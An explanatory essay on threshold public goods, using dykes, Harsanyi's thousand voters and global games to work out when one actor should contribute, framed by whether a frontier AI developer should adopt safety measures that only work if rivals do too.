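# Should one actor invest in safety that works only if its rivals adopt it too?

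## What is a good that only works if nearly everyone contributes?

A dyke protects the land behind it only if it has no gap. In the past, each village along a dyke had to maintain its own section, as Spiller and Bolle note in *Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games* (2017). Suppose five landowners share a dyke, and four repair their sections while the fifth lets his decay. The sea comes in through the fifth section and floods everyone, so the other four have made their repairs for nothing. Poor maintenance of the sea defences was the main cause of flooding across large parts of the south-western Netherlands in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, according to van Cruyningen's *From disaster to sustainability* (2014).

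Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, may face the same kind of problem. Some safety measures take time or money to adopt and lose much of their value if rivals do not adopt them too. Should one developer invest in such a measure without knowing whether the others will?

The dyke is a public good because once it protects one member of the group, the group has no practical way to deny that protection to the rest. *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision* (Hovi, 1986) takes this definition from the economist Mancur Olson. Many economists add a second condition, that one person's use leaves no less for the others. Hovi treats the two conditions separately, since a pie that nobody can be stopped from eating still runs out. The dyke meets both, because protecting one field leaves no less protection for the others.

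Someone who will enjoy a good without contributing has a reason to free-ride, or let others provide it. The fifth landowner, however, was flooded, so he did not get a free ride. Whether free-riding is possible depends on how the contributions combine.

### Four ways in which contributions combine

Contributions to a public good can combine in many ways. Economists long assumed that they add up, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, named two other possibilities.

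Under the sum rule, the amount of the good that everyone enjoys is the total of what each person contributes. For example, every bag of litter that anyone collects from a public beach makes the beach a little cleaner.

Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for all. If person *i* contributes *x<sub>i</sub>*, the group gets *X* = min *x<sub>i</sub>*. Hirshleifer's example, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, was an island called Anarchia. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own shore, and the lowest dyke determines how high the sea can rise before it floods the whole island. An inhabitant who wants two metres of protection therefore has no reason to build above one metre if his neighbour stops there.

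The best-shot rule is the reverse, *X* = max *x<sub>i</sub>*, so only the largest effort counts. Hirshleifer had in mind cases where anyone's effort might secure a single overwhelming prize. When neighbours search for a lost child, for example, only one of them needs to find the child.

Under a threshold rule, which is not one of Hirshleifer's three, the group gets the good if enough people contribute and otherwise gets nothing. Myatt and Wallace (2005) use the example of a committee quorum in *Production Targets and Free Disposal in the Private Provision of Public Goods*. If too few members attend, the committee can't decide anything, and those who came have wasted their time.

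Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described a family of rules that runs from the weakest link to the sum. Each rule ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and adds them up with a weight for each rank. If all the weight is on the smallest, the result is the weakest-link rule; if the weights are equal, it is the sum. If the weights decline from the smallest upwards, the smallest contribution matters most but the larger ones still count. Brooks quotes a list of weakest-link goods that includes an orchestra, on the ground that one bad player spoils the performance. An orchestra arguably belongs between the weakest link and the sum, since most audiences would still prefer a performance with one bad player to a performance with many.

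Brooks also objects that an islander could build a dyke around the whole of his own land. Suppose a square island has two owners, each holding half. Each owner's shore is two side-lengths long, and he needs one more side-length of dyke across the middle of the island to enclose his land. With 50% more dyke, he stays dry whatever his neighbour does, so staying dry on Anarchia does not strictly require both owners to contribute. More generally, a good requires everyone's contribution only where nobody can buy a private version of it at a tolerable price.

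### Notation and terms

If each person either contributes or does not, with nothing in between, the threshold rule covers two of the others. A weakest-link good is then one that requires all the contributions, and a best-shot good is one that requires a single contribution. One set of symbols is therefore enough:

- *n* is the number of actors in the group.
- *k* is the number of contributions that the good requires.
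- *c* is the cost of contributing, which a contributor pays whether or not the group gets the good.
- *b* is the benefit that each actor receives if the group gets the good, including any actor that did not contribute.

A good that only works if nearly everyone contributes is a threshold public good. A simplified model assumes that the benefit, *b*, exceeds the cost of contributing, *c*, and that both are the same for everyone. A contributor gets *b* − *c* if enough others contribute and −*c* if they do not. An actor that holds back gets *b* if the good is provided anyway and 0 if it is not. Hovi warns that conclusions from models with a yes-or-no choice do not always hold when people choose how much to give.

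If a good requires *k* contributions, an actor is pivotal when exactly *k* − 1 of the others contribute, because its own choice then decides whether the group gets the good. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor would gain by changing only its own choice, though the outcome can still be bad.

A self-interested actor counts only its own benefit and cost, while an impartial actor counts everyone's equally. If an impartial actor is pivotal, it therefore weighs a benefit of *n* × *b* against the cost *c*.

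### Three games with two players

Game theorists sort problems of this kind into a few standard games, three of which matter here. Each table below lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

The first example uses the sum rule. Two people share a beach. Clearing half of it takes 3 units of effort and gives each of them 2 units of benefit.

*Prisoner's dilemma*

| | Other contributes | Other holds back |
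|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Hold back** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other person clears her half, holding back brings 2 and contributing brings 1. If she does not, holding back brings 0 and contributing brings −1. Holding back is better either way, so the only equilibrium is for both to hold back and get 0, even though each would get 1 if both contributed. The name "prisoner's dilemma" comes from Albert Tucker's story of a prosecutor who separately tempts two prisoners to confess.

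Suppose the same two people each own half of a dyke. Repairing one half costs 1, and a sound dyke is worth 2 to each owner. Brooks takes this example from a textbook by Hirshleifer and Hirshleifer.

*Assurance game*

| | Other contributes | Other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **Hold back** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Only one payoff differs from the first table. A player who holds back while the other contributes gets 0 instead of 2, because half a dyke doesn't stop the flooding. Each owner now wants to contribute if the other does and hold back otherwise. Both "everyone contributes" and "nobody contributes" are equilibria, and both owners prefer the first. (There is a third, in which each player in effect tosses a coin.) The game is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

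An example from Spiller and Bolle illustrates the third game. Two colleagues share a printer with an empty toner cartridge. Changing the cartridge carries a penalty of 1 for lost time and dirty hands, and a working printer is worth 2 to each colleague.

*Chicken*

| | Other contributes | Other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Hold back** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

In a game of chicken, each player wants to do the opposite of the other. Changing the cartridge yourself is worthwhile only if nobody else will. There are two equilibria, in each of which exactly one player does the job, and each player would prefer it to be the other. The name comes from two drivers heading straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

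The printer is a borderline case of chicken. In chicken proper, a lone contributor does worse than one who has help. Hovi's example is a road that neighbours must clear of snow, which one person can do alone, but two people leave the road in better condition. A second person adds nothing when changing a toner cartridge, and theorists call this version the volunteer's dilemma.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised October 2025) defines the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game by how four payoffs are ranked. *R* is what each player gets if both contribute, *P* is what each gets if neither does, *T* is what a player gets for being the only one to hold back, and *S* is what a player gets for being the only one to contribute. The prisoner's dilemma has *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. In the assurance game, *R* is the highest and *S* the lowest, with *T* and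 *P* in between in either order. Chicken, in its usual form, has *T* > *R* > *S* > *P*.

### Why it matters whether the good requires everyone

With more than two actors, what is best for one of them depends on how many of the others contribute.

| Number of others who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than *k* − 1 | −*c* | 0 | Hold back |
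| Exactly *k* − 1 | *b* − *c* | 0 | Contribute |
| *k* or more | *b* − *c* | *b* | Hold back |

An actor can free-ride only in the bottom row, where the group gets the good without that actor's help. If the good requires everyone to contribute, so that *k* = *n*, the bottom row can never occur, because the other *n* − 1 actors cannot make *n* contributions. That leaves an assurance game. Hovi's example is quiet on a suburban Sunday morning, which a single lawnmower destroys. A resident who mows his lawn loses the quiet too, so nobody can free-ride on their neighbors' silence.

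Hirshleifer concluded from this that although groups tend to produce too little of a public good, the shortfall should be milder under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule. He thought this helps explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing their duty. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that free-riding would be least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under best shot, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. However, their players moved in sequence, and a player who can see that the first person has already contributed has much less to worry about than one who must choose without knowing what others will do.

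The assurance game is vulnerable to that worry. Hovi calls the outcome in which everyone contributes extremely unstable, because one defection gives all the others a reason to stop. Even a mistaken suspicion can be enough. If one resident wrongly suspects that a single neighbour cares more about his lawn than about the quiet, he may start his own mower, and soon the whole street is mowing.

If the requirement drops from five contributions out of five to four, the bottom row of the table applies again. Any one actor can hold back without harm if the other four contribute, and it is better off for doing so. Spiller and Bolle list the equilibria of such games in which nobody randomises. Every combination of exactly *k* contributors is an equilibrium, and so is the outcome in which nobody contributes if *k* is more than 1. With five actors, there are two equilibria when *k* = 5 and six when *k*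 = 4, because any of the five could be the one who stays out. Each would like to be that one, but if two of them hold back, the group gets nothing. The lower threshold prevents one careless or hostile actor from ruining the effort of the rest, but it also gives a willing contributor a new reason to doubt that its own contribution matters.

A group can sometimes choose its threshold. Myatt and Wallace consider a group that discards all contributions unless they reach a target, as when a committee makes no decisions without a quorum. A target at the right level makes every contributor pivotal, which removes the temptation to free-ride. But it can also create an equilibrium in which nobody contributes, because no actor is willing to meet the whole target alone.

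### Five landowners

The dyke from the beginning has five landowners, so *n* = 5, and it holds only if all five stretches are repaired, so *k* = 5. Repairing a stretch costs its owner *c* = 1, and a sound dyke is worth *b* = 2 to each landowner. John Harsanyi's example of 1,000 voters who must all turn out has the same structure.

If all five repair their stretches, each gains 2 − 1 = 1, and the group gains 5. If only four do, those four lose 1 each and the fifth gets 0. If nobody does, everyone gets 0.

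If his four neighbours have all repaired their stretches, a self-interested owner raises his payoff from 0 to 1 by repairing his own. An impartial owner in the same position has a much stronger reason to repair, because for a cost of 1 he brings a benefit of 2 to each of five people, 10 in all. But if even one neighbour has let his stretch go, neither kind of owner has a reason to repair, because the repair would cost 1 and benefit nobody. An impartial owner also has no reason to make an unnecessary repair. If four sound stretches were enough, the group would gain 10 − 4 = 6 from four repairs and only 10 − 5 = 5 from five. Both kinds of owner therefore need to know whether the other four will do their part before they spend anything.

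## How likely must the others' contributions be before one's own is worth making?

A landowner can't be certain that his four neighbours will contribute, so he has to decide how much doubt to accept before he spends anything. The economist John Harsanyi, writing in 1980, thought that such an actor would accept very little doubt. But his own example suggests a different answer when numbers are added.

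### Harsanyi's thousand voters

Harsanyi imagined 1,000 voters who all favour a very desirable measure, which passes only if all of them vote for it. Voting takes a little time and trouble. The voters cannot communicate or find out how many others have voted or will vote.

He supposed that the voters are act utilitarians, people who judge each action by its effect on everyone's total welfare. An act utilitarian is therefore an impartial actor. Wolfgang Schwarz (2014), in *Consequentialism and voting*, quotes Harsanyi's conclusion that each of them would vote only if "reasonably sure" that the other 999 would too. A single voter with doubts would stay at home and sink the measure, so Harsanyi thought its defeat fairly likely. (He meant this as an argument for rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow whichever rules would do the most good if everyone followed them.)

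Schwarz checked the claim. Let each vote cost 1 unit of welfare. The example is a dilemma only if the measure is worth more than the 1,000 units that the voters spend between them, so Schwarz values it at 2,000. An impartial voter then compares these totals for the whole group:

| | 998 others vote | All 999 others vote |
|---|---|---|
| **Vote** | −999 | 1,000 |
| **Stay at home** | −998 | −999 |

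If all the others vote, her vote turns a loss of 999 into a gain of 1,000, an improvement of 1,999. If even one of them stays at home, the measure fails anyway and her vote wastes 1 unit. Let *p* be the chance that all the others vote. Voting gives the better expected result when 1,999 × *p* exceeds 1 − *p*, which happens when *p* exceeds 1/2,000. She should stay at home only if she is more than 99.95% confident that at least one other person will too, so she doesn't need to be anywhere near "reasonably sure" that everyone else will vote.

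Even a one-in-2,000 chance that all 999 other people vote requires each of them to be very likely to vote. Suppose each votes independently with probability *r*. The chance that they all vote is *r*<sup>999</sup>, which reaches 1/2,000 only when *r* is about 99.24%. (At exactly that threshold an impartial voter is indifferent, which gives the game a further equilibrium, as a commenter on Schwarz's post pointed out.) If *r* is 99%, the chance falls to about one in 23,000, and an impartial voter should stay at home.

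Harsanyi's prediction therefore holds up better than his reasoning. If each of the others is 99.24% likely to vote, a voter expects seven or eight of them to be absent and still has just enough reason to vote, even though the measure will fail 1,999 times out of 2,000.

### The break-even probability

The same reasoning gives a rule for any group. A contribution always costs *c*, but it makes a difference only if the actor is pivotal. Let *p* now be the chance of being pivotal, which in Harsanyi's example is the chance that everyone else votes.

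- A self-interested actor gains *pb* − *c* on average, so it should contribute if *p* is greater than *c*/*b*.
- An impartial actor counts the benefit to all *n* members and gains *pnb* − *c* on average, so it should contribute if *p* is greater than *c*/(*nb*).

These two fractions are the break-even probabilities. In Schwarz's version of the example, 1,000 voters share 2,000 units, so *b* is 2. The break-even probability is therefore 1/2,000 for the impartial voter and 1/2 for the self-interested voter. Harsanyi's "reasonably sure" fairly describes the self-interested voter, but he mistakenly applied it to the impartial one.

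Each of the five landowners pays 1 for a repair and gets 2 from a sound dyke. A self-interested owner should repair if the chance that all four neighbours repair is above 0.5, and an impartial owner should repair if it is above 0.1. If each neighbour independently repairs with probability *r*, that chance is *r*<sup>4</sup>, so *r* must be above about 84% for the self-interested owner and 56% for the impartial one. Just above 56%, the impartial owner should repair his stretch even though the sea will still come in about nine times out of ten.

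The table keeps the cost at half the benefit and varies the size of the group. All members must contribute, and they act independently.

| Actors in the group | Self-interested: break-even probability | Reliability needed from each of the others | Impartial: break-even probability | Reliability needed from each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 50% | 1/4 | 25% |
| 5 | 1/2 | 84% | 1/10 | 56% |
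| 10 | 1/2 | 93% | 1/20 | 72% |
| 100 | 1/2 | 99.3% | 1/200 | 94.8% |
| 1,000 | 1/2 | 99.93% | 1/2,000 | 99.24% |

The impartial actor's break-even probability falls in inverse proportion to the size of the group, because more people benefit. But each extra member also multiplies the chance of full participation by *r*, and that chance shrinks much faster than the break-even probability. Both kinds of actor therefore need more reliable partners in a larger group, and the difference in the reliability they require almost disappears. The impartial actor's requirement is 28 percentage points lower than the self-interested actor's in a group of five, but less than one point lower in a group of 1,000.

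The rule assumes that contributors cannot get their money back if the good is not provided. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, analysed the game with and without refunds. When the good requires everyone to contribute, a refund means that a contributor pays only if it receives the benefit. Its average gain is then *p*(*b* − *c*), which is positive for any chance above zero. An owner who has already put clay and labour into a dyke gets no such refund.

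The rule also takes the other members' choices as fixed. Harsanyi makes the same assumption about act utilitarians in an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). A contribution that would persuade others to contribute is worth more than the rule implies.

### Why a joint plan needs better odds

Suppose the 1,000 voters could agree beforehand that everyone will vote. The plan costs the group 1,000 units and brings 2,000 if nobody falls ill or forgets. Schwarz points out that if the chance of such a mishap is greater than 1/2, a group that stays at home does better in the long run than one whose members all try to vote. In general, a joint plan costs *nc* and brings *nb* if it succeeds, so it is worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than *c*/*b*. Here that threshold is 1/2, whereas for an impartial voter deciding alone it is only 1/2,000.

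Both figures are correct because they apply to different decisions. The lone voter is deciding whether to spend one unit. The others will spend the remaining 999 or not whatever she does, so she treats those units as already spent. Whoever decides on the plan is deciding about all 1,000 units. If full turnout has a one-in-ten chance, a single extra vote brings 200 units on average for 1 unit spent, while a plan with the same odds brings the same 200 for about 1,000.

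Impartial voters can get stuck in a bad plan because none of them can call it off alone. Suppose all 1,000 try to vote, but accidents keep some away, so any given voter has only a one-in-ten chance that all the others turn up. Each is right to keep trying as long as the rest do, because giving up alone would save only 1 unit and make failure certain. Yet together they lose about 800 units on average, so they would all do better if everyone stopped trying.

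The joint plan and the self-interested actor have the same break-even probability, *c*/*b*. When costs and benefits are equal for everyone, each member's average payoff from the plan is an equal share of the group's, so a self-interested member is willing to join exactly the plans that are good for the group. A group deciding whether to launch a plan should therefore use *c*/*b*, even if all its members are impartial. The much lower figure, *c*/(*nb*), applies to an impartial actor deciding whether to join an effort that the others will make anyway.

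### When the good can do without one contributor

Now suppose that the dyke holds if any four of its five stretches are sound. An owner is then pivotal only if exactly three of his four neighbours repair. There are four ways to choose the neighbour who does not, so the chance is 4*r*<sup>3</sup>(1 − *r*). For a good that requires *k* contributions from a group of *n*, Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, give the general formula:

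*p* = [(*n* − 1)! / ((*k* − 1)! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *r*<sup>*k* − 1</sup> × (1 − *r*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>

The fraction in square brackets is the number of ways to choose *k* − 1 contributors from the *n* − 1 other members. If the good requires more than one contributor but not all *n*, the chance of being pivotal is zero when *r* is 0, rises to a single peak at *r* = (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1), and falls back to zero when *r* is 1.

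| Reliability of each neighbour | Chance of being pivotal if the dyke needs all five stretches | Chance of being pivotal if it needs four |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 8% |
| 50% | 6% | 25% |
| 75% | 32% | 42% |
| 80% | 41% | 41% |
| 90% | 66% | 29% |
| 95% | 81% | 17% |
| 99% | 96% | 4% |

With four stretches required, the chance that one owner's repair decides whether the dyke holds peaks at 0.42, when each neighbour is 75% reliable. A self-interested owner repairs only if that chance is at least 0.5, so he never repairs, however reliable his neighbours are. An impartial owner requires a chance of only 0.1, so he repairs if he thinks each neighbour's reliability is between about 33.5% and 97.3%. Below that range the dyke will probably fail even if he repairs, and above it the dyke will almost certainly hold without him.

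The fifth owner has less self-interested reason to repair if the dyke can hold with only four of its five stretches repaired. If each of the four neighbours is 90% reliable, there is a 66% chance that all of them will repair. In that case, the fifth repair saves everyone's land if the dyke needs all five stretches, but is useless if it needs only four.

Slack can still be very good for the group. If something like habit or law makes each of the five owners 90% reliable, the dyke holds 59% of the time when all five stretches must be sound and 92% of the time when four are enough. Slack causes trouble only when people contribute because they expect to be pivotal.

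The peak of 0.42 also depends on treating the neighbours as interchangeable. An owner who knows that three particular neighbours will repair and that the fourth will not is certain to be pivotal, so even a self-interested owner would do the work. This is one of the equilibria that Spiller and Bolle listed, but to reach it the owners have to settle which of them stays out.

Adding members while the requirement stays the same lowers the peak chance of being pivotal. If the dyke needs four repairs and any owner can make one, that peak is 0.42 with five owners and 0.35 with six, and it falls towards 0.22 as the number grows. Nöldeke and Peña show that once *c*/*b*, the cost of contributing relative to the good's value to a member, exceeds the peak, nobody contributes in any equilibrium where all members behave alike. In their example, a good requires six contributions, each costing a fifth of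 what the good is worth to a member. Only groups of 22 or fewer can obtain it in an equilibrium of this kind.

In practice, nobody may know how many sound stretches a dyke needs. McBride (2003) found that this uncertainty makes a contributor more likely to be pivotal when the good is valuable enough, but reduces participation when the benefits are small. The effect can also go either way for the five owners if their dyke, instead of certainly needing four repairs, is equally likely to need three, four or five. If each neighbour is 95% reliable, the uncertainty raises an owner's chance of being pivotal from 17% to 33%, because he can no longer assume that the others' work is enough. If each is 75% reliable, it lowers the chance from 42% to 32%.

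Harsanyi's essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* gives an example with far more supporters to spare. A measure that needs a simple majority has 1,000 supporters, and about 800 opponents will vote against it. One supporter's vote is decisive only if exactly 800 of the other 999 supporters vote. Harsanyi thought this so unlikely that most act utilitarians would not bother to vote, and the measure would fail, "possibly with disastrous consequences for their society".

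He gave no figures here either. If the supporters act independently, the chance that any one supporter's vote is decisive peaks at about 3%, when each is 80% likely to vote. If the measure is worth 2,000 times the burden of voting, as in Schwarz's calculation, an impartial supporter should vote when she thinks each of the others is between about 76% and 84% likely to do so. At 90%, the calculated chance that her vote is decisive is one in 300 billion billion.

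### When the others' choices move together

That last figure is not believable. A supporter who expects a turnout of 90% could easily be wrong by ten points, and the chance of that is far greater than one in 300 billion billion. The formula leaves out this possibility because it treats *r* as known exactly. In a large group, the individual surprises then cancel out and the total is almost certain.

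Barnett, in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, traces a well-known argument against voting to this mistake. The philosopher Jason Brennan imagined an election with about 122 million voters, in which the better candidate's victory is worth $33 billion to the public and each voter independently has a 50.5% chance of supporting her. One more vote for her is then worth $4.77 × 10<sup>−2650</sup>. Barnett changes the 50.5% to exactly 50%, and the value of the vote rises to more than a million dollars. The model also makes it practically impossible for a candidate slightly behind in the polls to win. In an election with 500,000 voters and the same 50.5%, the underdog's chance of even a tie is less than one in a trillion.

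Barnett instead estimates the chance of a tie from the underdog's chance of winning. In his example, a million citizens besides the voter are certain to vote, and the underdog has a 10% chance of winning. Favourites who lose usually lose narrowly. In United States Senate races from 2010 to 2018, 11 of the 12 who lost came within ten percentage points of the winner. Barnett assumes only that at least half of favourites' losses are this narrow, which gives at least a 5% chance that the favourite gets between 45% and 50% of the vote. That range contains about 50,000 possible results. An exact tie is at least as likely as any other result in the range because it is closest to what the polls predict, so its chance is at least 5% divided by 50,000, or one in a million. On this estimate, a vote in Brennan's election is worth at least $134.92.

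More generally, Barnett concludes that an impartial citizen should vote if the chance of being decisive is at least 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of citizens, and the average citizen would gain more than twice as much from the better candidate winning as the voter gives up by voting. This is the break-even rule for impartial actors with an extra factor of two, because the better candidate would already have an even chance of winning a tie decided by coin toss.

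Barnett's estimate does not apply to a good that requires everyone to contribute. A tie lies in the middle of the possible results, with many less likely results beyond it. Full participation is the last possible result, so its probability has no comparable lower limit. If the most likely outcome is that a few people drop out, full participation may be much less likely than any of the outcomes near it. Its probability then depends on whether some common cause could bring everybody in at once.

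Suppose the landowners' decisions depend on the harvest. Each neighbour repairs with a probability of 90% in a good year and 30% in a bad year, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. Each neighbour is therefore 60% reliable on average. If the four decided independently, all of them would repair 13% of the time, but here they all do so 33% of the time, because a good year makes all four more likely to repair. If the four always did the same thing, the chance that all of them repair would equal the chance that one does. A self-interested owner would then need neighbours who are 50% reliable, instead of the 84% needed when they decide independently.

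If the dyke needs only four stretches, the same harvests lower the chance that an owner's repair decides the outcome from 35% to 18%. In good years the others tend to do enough without him, and in bad years they tend to do too little for his repair to matter. If the other four always act alike, his repair never makes a difference, because it would do so only if exactly three of them repaired. Correlation between the others' choices therefore strengthens the case for contributing when the good requires everyone, but can weaken it when the good can be provided without everyone.

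The effect is much larger in a large group. Suppose one of Harsanyi's voters believes there is a one in 100 chance that something, perhaps a strictly enforced law, will bring all the others to the polls, and that otherwise each of them is 90% likely to vote. Overall, each is then 90.1% likely to vote. If she used that figure in the formula for independent voters, she would put the chance of full turnout at about one in 10<sup>45</sup>, but by her own beliefs it is about one in 100. An impartial voter with those beliefs should vote, almost entirely because the law is possible.

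Contributing can be justified even for someone who knows nothing about how reliable the others are. If a voter regards every level of reliability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then every number of other voters from 0 to 999 is equally likely too, and the chance that all of them vote is one in 1,000. That is twice the impartial break-even probability. The result holds for any group and any threshold, because the chance of being pivotal is 1/*n* and the average benefit to the group is therefore *nb*/*n* = *b*, which is more than *c*. But hardly anyone is that ignorant, and a voter who knows how often people fall ill or forget has good reason to think that the chance of a perfect turnout among 1,000 people is much lower than one in 1,000. Schwarz concedes that the true chance may often be below 1/2,000, though he adds that few real goods require everyone to contribute.

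### Can anyone use probabilities this small?

Some people would rather ignore a tiny chance than multiply it by a large benefit. Barnett answers with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose each component of a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance, on any day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. Engineers who ignored all chances that small would soon have a catastrophe, because there are many components, reactors and days. Barnett does not regard this argument as conclusive, and it works best for risks that recur. In any case, 1/2,000 is far larger than the chances at issue in national elections, and the landowners' 0.1 and 0.5 are not small.

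A single contribution can be worth making even when there is no exact threshold for success. Others doubt that one contribution can ever be decisive, since an election close enough to turn on one vote, for example, would go to a recount. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, mentions that he dealt with this question in the appendix to a 2004 paper. Averaging over the possible vote totals weakens this objection. If one more vote adds one percentage point to the chance of winning at each of 100 neighbouring totals, a voter is about 100 times as likely to face one of those totals as to face an exact tie, but her vote then has a hundredth of the effect, so its average effect is about the same as if a tie were decisive. Likewise, if a dyke gets gradually weaker with each bad stretch, every owner still has some reason to repair.

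The harder problem is estimating that probability reliably. Gelman blames innumeracy, at least partly, for estimates as low as 10<sup>−90</sup> for the probability that one vote is decisive. Past elections are a better guide. Almost no large election ends in a tie, so some researchers count near misses. Barnett explains that they treat each election with a margin under 100 votes as one hundredth of a case in which one vote was decisive.

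Near misses are less informative when a good requires everyone to contribute. A group that always falls one short may be close to success, or it may have one member who will never contribute. The record looks the same in both cases, but the next contribution can be pivotal only in the first.

With 1,000 voters who must all turn out, the answer is also far too sensitive to the estimate of the others' reliability. If the others are each 99% reliable and independent, the chance that they all vote is one in 23,000, and an impartial voter should stay at home. If they are 99.5% reliable, the chance is about one in 150, and the expected benefit of her vote is more than 13 times the burden of casting it. Nobody can judge the reliability of 999 strangers to within half a percentage point, so the objection succeeds here. The calculation can refute Harsanyi's claim that the voter must be reasonably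 sure the others will vote, but she can't use it to decide whether to vote.

Five landowners are in a better position. An owner who thinks that each of his four neighbours is 70% likely to repair, and that they decide independently, estimates a 24% chance that all four will. If the true figure for each neighbour is anywhere from 60% to 80%, the chance that all four will repair is between 13% and 41%. Throughout that range, an impartial owner should repair and a self-interested one should not.

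## How can one actor judge whether the others will contribute?

An owner who thinks each neighbour is 70% likely to repair can work out whether to repair his own stretch, but he needs some basis for that figure. He could try to deduce it from his neighbours' interests, assuming they reason as he does, or he could look at what people have done in similar situations. Game theorists have mostly tried deduction, while experimenters have watched people play, and their answers often differ.

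### Everyone, no one, or a matter of chance

If the dyke needs all five repairs, everyone repairing is an equilibrium, and so is nobody repairing. According to McBride's *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (2004), Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) were the first to model such choices as a game. They showed that when everyone knows how many contributions the good requires, an efficient equilibrium always exists, though inefficient ones can also exist.

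One of the inefficient ones has each owner leave his decision to chance. An owner will do that only if repairing and not repairing are equally good for him, which means that his neighbours must be exactly as reliable as he needs to break even. For a self-interested owner, that is about 84%. Bolle and Spiller (2016), in *Not efficient but payoff dominant*, give the general formula for a good that needs everyone:

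*p*\* = (*c*/*b*)<sup>1/(*n* − 1)</sup>

Here *p*\* is the probability with which each actor contributes. For impartial owners, *nb* takes the place of *b*, and *p*\* is about 56%.

Arif, who pointed out this equilibrium in a comment on Schwarz's *Consequentialism and voting*, also noticed that, oddly, *p*\* falls as the good becomes more valuable. If a sound dyke were worth 10 to each self-interested owner instead of 2, *p*\* would fall from 84% to 56%, and the dyke would hold 6% of the time instead of 42%. As the benefit grows, an owner stays indifferent only if his repair is less likely to matter, which means his neighbours must be less likely to make theirs.

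In this equilibrium, self-interested owners get 0 on average, no more than if nobody repaired. Impartial owners keep repairing even when success is unlikely, and as a group they lose 2.25 units on average. Arif suggested that this might be an objection to Schwarz, since a society of act utilitarians could calculate correctly and still end up in this equilibrium. Schwarz replied that he was tempted to call it irrational not to expect the others to aim for the best equilibrium, but he admitted that standard decision theory doesn't require that expectation.

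The equilibrium in which owners repair only some of the time is unlikely to last. A self-interested owner does best to always repair if each neighbour is 85% reliable, and to never repair if each is 83% reliable. A small drift in reliability therefore leads to either everyone repairing or no one repairing. McBride shows that this kind of equilibrium is stable only where more reliable partners make a contributor's choice less likely to decide whether the good is provided. When a good needs everyone to contribute, more reliable partners always make her choice more likely to decide it.

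So *p*\* works better as a dividing line than as a forecast. Owners will repair if they believe their neighbours are more reliable than *p*\*, and won't if they believe the opposite. Either belief comes true when all the owners share it. This explains Arif's result, which seemed odd. A more valuable dyke lowers the line from 84% to 56%, so the owners need less confidence in one another to end up with a sound dyke.

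### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

An owner still has to guess which side of the line his neighbours' beliefs are on. In 1988, Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten published a theory of how players choose among several equilibria, with two criteria that matter here.

An equilibrium is payoff dominant if everyone does better in it than in any other equilibrium. By that criterion all five owners repair, because each then gets 1 instead of 0.

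Risk dominance identifies the safer choice for a player who doesn't know which equilibrium the others have in mind. In the version Bolle and Spiller use for their games, each player assumes that every other player is as likely to contribute as not. For a landowner, the chance that all four neighbours repair is then 1/16, far below the 1/2 he needs, so he doesn't repair. His neighbours reason the same way, so nobody repairs. Under this version of the test, the owners would all repair only if a sound dyke were worth more than 16 times the cost of a repair.

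Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi had changed his mind by 1995, as Spiller and Bolle note. Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance is obviously the right criterion. Payoff dominance assumes the confidence that the owner is trying to justify, and the 50% in the test for risk dominance seems arbitrary.

### What a little doubt about the costs can do

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme proposed a less arbitrary starting point in 1993. In what they called a global game, the players have slightly different information about the payoffs.

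Suppose a repair costs every owner the same amount, and each owner estimates that cost with a small error. An owner whose estimate is below zero, perhaps because a subsidy more than covers the work, will make the repair regardless of what the others do. An owner whose estimate is just above zero knows that his neighbours' estimates are close to his and may well be below zero, so he has good reason to expect them to repair, and he repairs too. An owner with a slightly higher estimate can then expect neighbours like him to repair, and the same reasoning extends to still higher estimates.

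A similar chain of reasoning runs down from a cost of 2, which is what the dyke is worth to each owner. No owner repairs if he thinks repairing costs more than that. An owner whose estimate is just under 2 doesn't repair either, because a neighbour's estimate may be over 2. The two chains meet at a single cost, below which everyone repairs and above which no one does.

To find that cost, suppose an owner's estimate equals it. Each neighbour will repair if his own estimate is lower. The owner has no reason to think his estimate is high or low compared with the others, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the five. The chance that it is the highest, and that all four neighbours therefore repair, is 1/5. A repair then brings him 2 × 1/5 = 0.4 on average, so the dividing cost is 0.4. Because a repair actually costs 1, nobody repairs.

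In general, the owner at the dividing line considers every number of other contributors, from 0 to *n* − 1, equally likely. A self-interested actor with that belief contributes only if *b*/*n* exceeds *c*, which means the ratio *b*/*c* must exceed *n*. The five landowners have a ratio of 2 and would need more than 5.

The table gives the ratio of benefit to cost above which a self-interested actor contributes to a good that needs everyone.

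| Actors in the group | Each of the others contributes with probability 1/2, independently | Every number of other contributors is equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 16 | 5 |
| 10 | 512 | 10 |

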